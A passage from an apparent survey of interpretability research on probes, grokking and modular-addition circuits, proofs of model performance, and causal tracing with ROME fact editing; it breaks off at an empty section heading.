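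Less information remains in the output than in the internal layers. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software often shows only the highest few. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three image-and-text models simple scenes and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained linear probes to predict other facts, such as the number of objects the question had not mentioned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average error in this number was 2.0 for a simple guess, 0.6 for a probe on the best layer, 1.8 for a probe on the top two output scores, and 0.8 for a probe on several hundred scores. With only 20 scores per question, a probe could still name the colour of the object in the question 48% of the time, compared with 12% by guessing.

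A model's output can reveal a text prompt in a similar way. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) reconstructed hidden instructions from the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens over several steps (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*).

### Probes and the ease of extraction

Each probe in these experiments estimates information about one chosen property. Probes cannot find properties that nobody has labeled, which is one reason researchers also use sparse autoencoders (covered in a later section). In many studies, researchers have trained probes to find parts of speech or grammatical relations in a layer, and have taken high accuracy as evidence that the model learned grammar.

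Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that information alone cannot support this conclusion. Let S be a sentence, R the model's vectors for it, and T a grammatical label. The model computes R from S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S) by the data processing inequality. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, S can be worked out from R, so I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R) and the two are equal. Every layer would then hold as much information about the label as the sentence does, however well or badly the model had been trained.

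A trained network can still make information easier to extract. In the counting network from the first section, the two inputs together determine the answer to exclusive-or, and the hidden layer holds the same 1 bit of information about it. A linear probe cannot compute the answer from the inputs, but it can from the hidden layer, by calculating p − 2q.

Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best available probe to measure information, because a weak probe underestimates it. They compared how much information BERT, a language model from 2018, and word vectors that ignore context provide about parts of speech in 11 languages. BERT seemed to provide more in only five of them. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 bits with the context-free vector and 0.23 bits with BERT's. In Turkish, BERT appeared to hold less information than the context-free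 vectors. This is impossible if BERT's vectors identify the word, so the probes must have failed to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues called for a proper definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A powerful probe can learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving every word type a random label. For example, "dog" might get label 17 and "run" label 4 in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them.

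Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe was hardly better at identifying parts of speech but much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on random labels to 80.6% and barely affected the score on parts of speech.

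Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0. Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a great deal of it. Their objection matters when the aim is to measure information, but the control is still useful for finding out what the model has made easy to extract. It gives no definite threshold, however.

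A control has to account for any shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

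Running a probe on an untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the network's design. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image networks. They used a linear function of each layer's output to reconstruct the patch of activations the layer had received. In seven of the networks, the function recovered nearly all the variation in the input to the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10% to 40% for the last such layer. Much of the loss depended on how narrow a layer was compared with the variety of its inputs. Trained weights did not consistently preserve more or less than random ones, so a drop in recovery from layer to layer is not by itself evidence that training taught the network to compress.

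### Removing the information

Neither control shows whether the model uses what a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking how well BERT could still predict words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used from every vector, and repeated the process with a new probe until a probe could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

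Removing a direction means setting a vector's component along it to zero. If a probe relies on the first coordinate, removing that direction turns the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). Removal may damage the vector even if the property doesn't matter, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and the model predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

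| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

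Removing information about part of speech from BERT's representations damaged its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is evidence that BERT uses this information to predict words. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, even though a probe could detect it well. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which destroys nearly all the information in the representation whichever directions they are.

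In this experiment BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the words were hidden, as they are when BERT is trained, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. So BERT may use this information slightly after all. Elazar and colleagues changed only the last layer here, and earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries to build the vectors. The method can also leave behind information that a linear probe cannot detect, and it can remove other properties correlated with the target.

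### A model that plays Othello

Editing a property to a new value gives more specific evidence than removing it, because researchers can predict how the output should change. The best-known example uses a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model learned to predict the next move from millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without being given the rules or shown a board. After training on random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

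Li and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and let the model continue its computation from there. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the edited board. Its lists of predicted moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model cannot simply have been reproducing games from its training data.

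Linear probes had failed on this model, with errors on more than 20% of squares. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players, so it can use the same calculation on every turn if it records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Working out a disc's colour from this requires knowing whose turn it is, and combining the two facts is an exclusive-or problem, which a linear probe cannot solve. With the new labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate in the later layers, and adding or subtracting the directions they found changed the moves the model predicted. Someone who had tried linear probes with only the colour labels might have concluded that the model had no usable record of the board.

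Researchers disagree about whether this record amounts to a general "world model" of Othello. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others argued in 2024 that the model works out the board with many narrow rules, each covering a few squares and moves, rather than one general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models treat two sequences of moves as equivalent when they lead to the same board. A model trained on random games did well on this test, but one trained on championship games often failed, even though nearly all its moves were legal.

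In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The models often got squares wrong but got enough right to determine which moves were legal. This suggests that they had learned to distinguish boards mainly by the moves available next. The editing experiments do not contradict this, because Li and colleagues judged each edit by the legal moves that followed and would not have noticed errors on squares that did not affect those moves.

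## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

The Othello experiments showed that a model kept a record of the board, but not how it built one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the procedure a transformer used for a simpler task, modular addition, from its weights, and then tested their explanation by changing the network (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Researchers have since checked this explanation more closely than almost any other explanation of a neural network, and parts of it are still disputed.

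### Grokking

The task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. People add modulo 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with one attention layer of four heads and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU units. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. Training continued, and after about 10,000 epochs its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

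Power, Burda and colleagues first reported and named this delayed jump from memorising to generalising in *Grokking* (2022). They also found that networks with fewer training examples needed more training before they generalised.

### Adding on a circle

The network places each number at a point on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then multiplies these values together to get the point for the sum:

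cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Going past 113 just means going past the top of the circle, so the network never has to subtract anything. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network's score for a candidate answer c is a weighted sum of the two values it has just computed, with weights that depend only on c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

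The same calculation works modulo 7, where one step around the circle is 51.4°. To add 3 and 6, the network would store 3 as (−0.901, 0.434) and 6 as (0.623, −0.782). The first formula gives −0.562 + 0.339 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.271 + 0.704 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) is at 102.9°, or two steps around the circle, which is correct because 3 + 6 is 2 modulo 7. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.623, and the other answers score less than 0.

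### Why one frequency is not enough

Modulo 113, neighbouring points on the circle are much closer together. The best wrong answer scores 0.9985 whichever single frequency the network uses, so a small error could change the output. Frequencies differ in which wrong answers they rate highly, however, and adding their scores together makes the correct answer stand out. With all three frequencies available modulo 7, every wrong answer gets the same low total:

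| Distance from the correct answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

The main network of Nanda and colleagues used only five of its 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which differs from it by 16, scores 2.59. The gap is therefore 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency.

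### Four lines of evidence

The first sign of this algorithm was periodic patterns throughout the network. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the table that turns each number into its starting activations. Only six frequencies were appreciably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. Attention scores and the activations of individual neurons also rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed.

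They then examined the weights that turn the MLP layer's activations into output scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of these weights. The waves cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which the formulas predict, explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations along those directions.

The third line of evidence came from single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. The other 79 fit the account less well.

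A network that did not use the waves could also fit this evidence, so the researchers ran ablations. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else from the scores reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP layer's activations halved the loss. Removing those directions raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

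The network's performance therefore depends on the parts that the explanation identifies. Deleting the rest improves performance, which suggests that the rest is mostly leftover interference. But because the rest does affect performance, the algorithm is only a simplified description of the network.

### Following the circuit during training

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for those frequencies in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour.

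Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves for the five key frequencies remain in the output scores. It falls as the circuit becomes good enough to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network relies on a memorised table, because the table is spread across many frequencies and removing five barely affects it. It is high if the network relies on the circuit for its answers to the training pairs.

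The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit forms during the long period when test accuracy is not improving. Test accuracy jumps only when the network loses the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on unseen pairs. Weight decay probably drives both changes, because it favours small weights and the circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. They generalised without a delay when they had enough training data.

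Other experiments support the idea that the two solutions compete. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict two new effects and then observed them. In one, called ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the overall size of the weights to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

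Researchers need the finished circuit to define progress measures of this kind, so Nanda and colleagues could not have used theirs to predict when the jump would come. Even so, they explained more about training than most work on circuits does. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single point in training, and so describe a mechanism without explaining why it developed.

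*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network as it trains. The winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and on how well its incoming and outgoing waves line up. This helps explain why networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with different frequencies.

### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found what they took to be a second algorithm. They called it the pizza and the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the clock. The pizza also puts numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

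The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, in a direction halfway between them. Modulo 7, the points for 3 and 6 average to (−0.139, −0.174), which is at 231.4°. Doubling this angle and subtracting a full turn gives 102.9°, the angle for 2, which is the sum of 3 and 6 modulo 7. ReLU units can do the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

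Its drawback is that the average may be close to the centre of the circle. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

so it depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 1 + 1 the correct answer scores 1, but for 3 + 6 it scores only 0.22, while the clock would give it 1 in both cases. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the pizza cannot tell that one sum is 8 and the other 10. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

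Two tests distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock. The pizza uses only the average of the two inputs' stored values, so a small change to either input's values affects the output in the same way. The first test measures how similar these effects are, on a scale where 1 means identical. The network identified as a pizza scored 0.99, and the one identified as a clock scored 0.33. The second test measures how much the correct answer's score varies for reasons other than the distance between the inputs. The result was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock.

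The two networks differed mainly in their attention. The pizza network always gave both inputs equal attention, whereas the clock network could learn how much to give each. When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed the two kinds of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some seemed to use both at once. Many used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, and around 10% of the deeper ones, stored the numbers on clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained. Someone who had studied only the original network would not have known about these alternatives.

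### Doubts about the distinction

Later work blurred the contrast between the clock and the pizza. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier studies had described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other. They found that in pizza networks, neurons sharing a frequency respond most strongly at different angles, spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be exactly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), apart from the factor that depends on the distance between the inputs.

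But when Yip and colleagues compared the two formulas with the output scores of their main pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced the clock formula's better fit to a second, weaker wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the correct answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite each other, where the pizza method is weakest.

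In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They plotted the values entering all the neurons that shared a frequency. In both kinds of network, the points formed a flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues had described it, does not arise in practice.

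A pizza network can therefore produce outputs that fit the clock formula, and a clock network can have the pizza's internal geometry. Two networks with the same representation may still use it differently, and the tests by Zhong and colleagues did find differences. The original ablation results still hold, because both algorithms depend on the same few frequencies and end with the same waves, but the ablations could not show how the network gets from the inputs to those waves.

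### Rival accounts of shuffling

A similar dispute arose over networks that learned to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same result as doing one and then the other. The 120 possible shuffles form a mathematical group, as do the numbers from 0 to 112 under modular addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argued that networks solve all such tasks with a generalised form of the clock. They represent each element as a matrix, just as a rotation can be written as a matrix, and multiply the matrices. Like the original study, the paper gave four lines of evidence. The learned matrices varied between networks, and the paper warned that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others.

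*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six items. It argued instead that they sort shuffles into cosets, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that send the top card to a particular position, and that several facts of this kind together identify the answer. The paper advised researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly, even though in this case they could run the network on every possible input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then found structure that both accounts had missed in the same kind of network, and argued that neither fully explained the network's behaviour.

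### A common description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the clock, pizza and coset accounts are versions of one more general strategy. This strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

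In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds only to the remainder after division by 6, because its wave repeats every six numbers. It can therefore narrow the answer to certain remainders. Modulo 67, the wave does not repeat exactly every six numbers, but the neuron still responds almost identically to a set of numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency picks out a different set containing the answer, and the output layer selects the number common to all the sets.

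The number of frequencies needed for a clear answer provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the formula, seven random frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score will exceed every other by a quarter of the maximum score. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number needed to 13. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. In plain networks of up to four layers, replacing each neuron's input with simple waves in a and b, the two numbers being added, left accuracy at 100%.

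This description fits many networks partly because it omits the details that distinguish the clock from the pizza. It would not be enough to predict the effect of editing a particular neuron. McCracken and colleagues also found that plain networks with a single hidden layer learn every possible frequency unless the networks can learn how to represent the input numbers. The researchers do not know why. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses a network that learns every frequency, for a class of groups that includes addition modulo any odd number. It proves that, with very many neurons, training spreads the neurons evenly over frequencies and angles. Each neuron's contribution contains errors, which cancel when the output layer adds the contributions.

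### Proofs as a test of explanations

Ablation results depend on what researchers remove and what they put in its place. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, using the explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves this without an explanation, but that proof is very long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

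They tried this on a task even simpler than modular addition, finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their transformers had one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. The researchers trained 151 of these networks and tried 102 ways of turning the explanation into a proof. The table gives averages for some of them.

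| What the proof uses | Calculations | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with cruder limits on error | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The second proof is short because an attention head's output is a weighted average, so a network that is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be correct on sequences that mix them. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. In networks where this was closer to exactly true, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy, as expected if the test measures faithfulness.

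The guarantees fall well below the true accuracy mainly because of the parts that the explanation treats as noise. An ablation might set these parts to zero or to their average, but a proof has to hold even if they take the most harmful values possible. Suppose a score contains 100 unexplained errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1. The problem gets worse when errors pass through successive matrices. In one case, simplifying each matrix separately produced a limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

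A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, although other explanations might support an equally good proof. A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about the mechanism but not explain why the remaining errors cancel.

Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. In their main network, the sum of the neurons' contributions differed from the exact area under the curve by 3% to 5%. Without checking every input, they could prove only that the difference was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound under 100% shows that their account captures something about the layer, but the gap between the bound and the measured difference shows how much about the errors they could not explain. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's incoming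 weights had the same main frequency as its outgoing weights, which their account requires.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge how accurate and how simple any explanation of a mechanism is, however researchers arrived at it. So far researchers have had to write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. That paper explores proofs based on crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but find features shared between layers. A later section describes how a large language model adds numbers, but nobody has yet produced a comparable proof for that mechanism.

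## Locating a fact inside a language model

Nobody has explained the weights of a large language model as completely as those of the small networks that add numbers. A more modest aim is to find which parts of a model matter when it recalls a particular fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a method called causal tracing, then changed the facts the model recalled by editing the weights they had identified. The edits worked, but later research showed that similar edits also work in layers where tracing finds little that matters to recall.

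### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, so it intervenes on the model instead of only recording its activations. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers record its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
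3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation, at one layer and one token, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information that later layers can use to produce the answer. The method measures this with two differences:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

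indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect is "indirect" because it concerns the influence that the subject's name has on the answer by way of the restored activation.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability to as much as 15.0%. This indirect effect of 6.5 points was about a third of the total. They restored ten layers together because restoring a single MLP output usually had almost no effect.

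### The middle MLP layers

Two places in the model had large indirect effects. One was the last few layers at the final token of the prompt, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the residual stream in layer 15 alone had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. Attention layers contributed little at this token, with an effect of at most 1.6 points even when the researchers restored ten of them.

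Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers processed the information or merely passed it on. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now had little effect, while restoring a later one worked nearly as well as before. The middle MLP layers therefore seemed necessary for recalling the fact from the subject's name.

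The researchers proposed that these layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention then copies the relevant one to the end of the prompt. This describes the average across prompts, and individual cases can differ. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", the last word of the name.

### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should change what the model outputs about the fact. An MLP layer in a transformer has two weight matrices. The first turns the residual stream into a longer vector of hidden activations, k, and the second, W, turns k into the layer's output, Wk. Meng and colleagues treated W as a lookup table in which k is the key for a subject and Wk is the information stored about it.

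Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), averages the hidden activations for the subject over several short texts to get a key k\*. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C records which hidden activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and helps keep other facts intact. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), the output for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, and the output for one with the key (0.2, 1) changes by a fifth as much as the output for k\*.

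Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 87.9% on rephrased prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

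Edits also generalised best at the last token of the subject's name and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. This seemed to strongly confirm that the facts were stored there.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly, and edited each fact separately at nine layers. Tracing located many of the facts in layers outside the range that researchers usually edited.

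One measure of an edit's success is (p′ − p)/(1 − p), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5 because it is half the largest possible rise, from 0.2 to 1.

If editing a fact where it is stored helps, facts with larger tracing effects at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in ROME's success each piece of information explained.

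| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It was most informative when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, as in tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

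Tracing could still be right about where the information is, despite these results, because every layer adds to the residual stream and one layer can override another. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle", and no other layer favours any city. Tracing would correctly point to layer 5. An edit that makes layer 9 add 6 to the score for "Paris" would still change the answer, although layer 9 held no information about the Space Needle. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there, and tracing a fact to a layer is not enough reason to edit that layer.

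### Editing research in 2026

Newer work mostly supports this separation, though tracing can be a good guide in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, and edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably does not explain the difference. These correlations compare layers, as the original study did, and do not show that tracing can pick the best layer for each fact.

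The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three different prompts traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but if a fact is stored in one layer, rephrasing the question should not change which layer is found. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more systematic difference for general rules. A rule's formula and verbal description had their largest effects in earlier layers than its individual instances did, which suggests that editing a single layer may not update all three.

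Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, though it does not always find the best ones. *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined indirect effect. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3, which processes both images and text. On a fine-grained test of whether edits generalised, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers and 76.3 for layers chosen separately for each input. The traced layers did worst on the matching test of whether other knowledge stayed intact.

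### Noise, swaps and scores

Tracing results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL to compare adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16, while swapping produced a peak that hardly stood out and was a fifth to a half as high.

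Noise may disrupt the model as well as remove information, because it makes the activations unlike any the model had in training. The evidence comes from prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%, while a swap only reversed the names' roles. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swaps produced sharper peaks than noise did.

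Restoring several layers together produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The results also depended on the measure of success. When Zhang and Nanda used swaps and measured the probability of the correct answer, the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of the tokens in the middle of the name. When they instead measured the difference between the scores for the correct and incorrect answers, the ratio was only 1.22. When they measured the score difference but used noise instead of swaps, the ratio was 0.77, meaning the middle tokens had the larger effect.

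Measuring probability can also hide parts of a model that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 3%, restoring such a part can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by swapping words where possible, measuring score differences, and testing single layers before groups. By these standards, the evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a narrow band of middle layers is weaker than it looks in the original figures.

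### Compensation after an ablation

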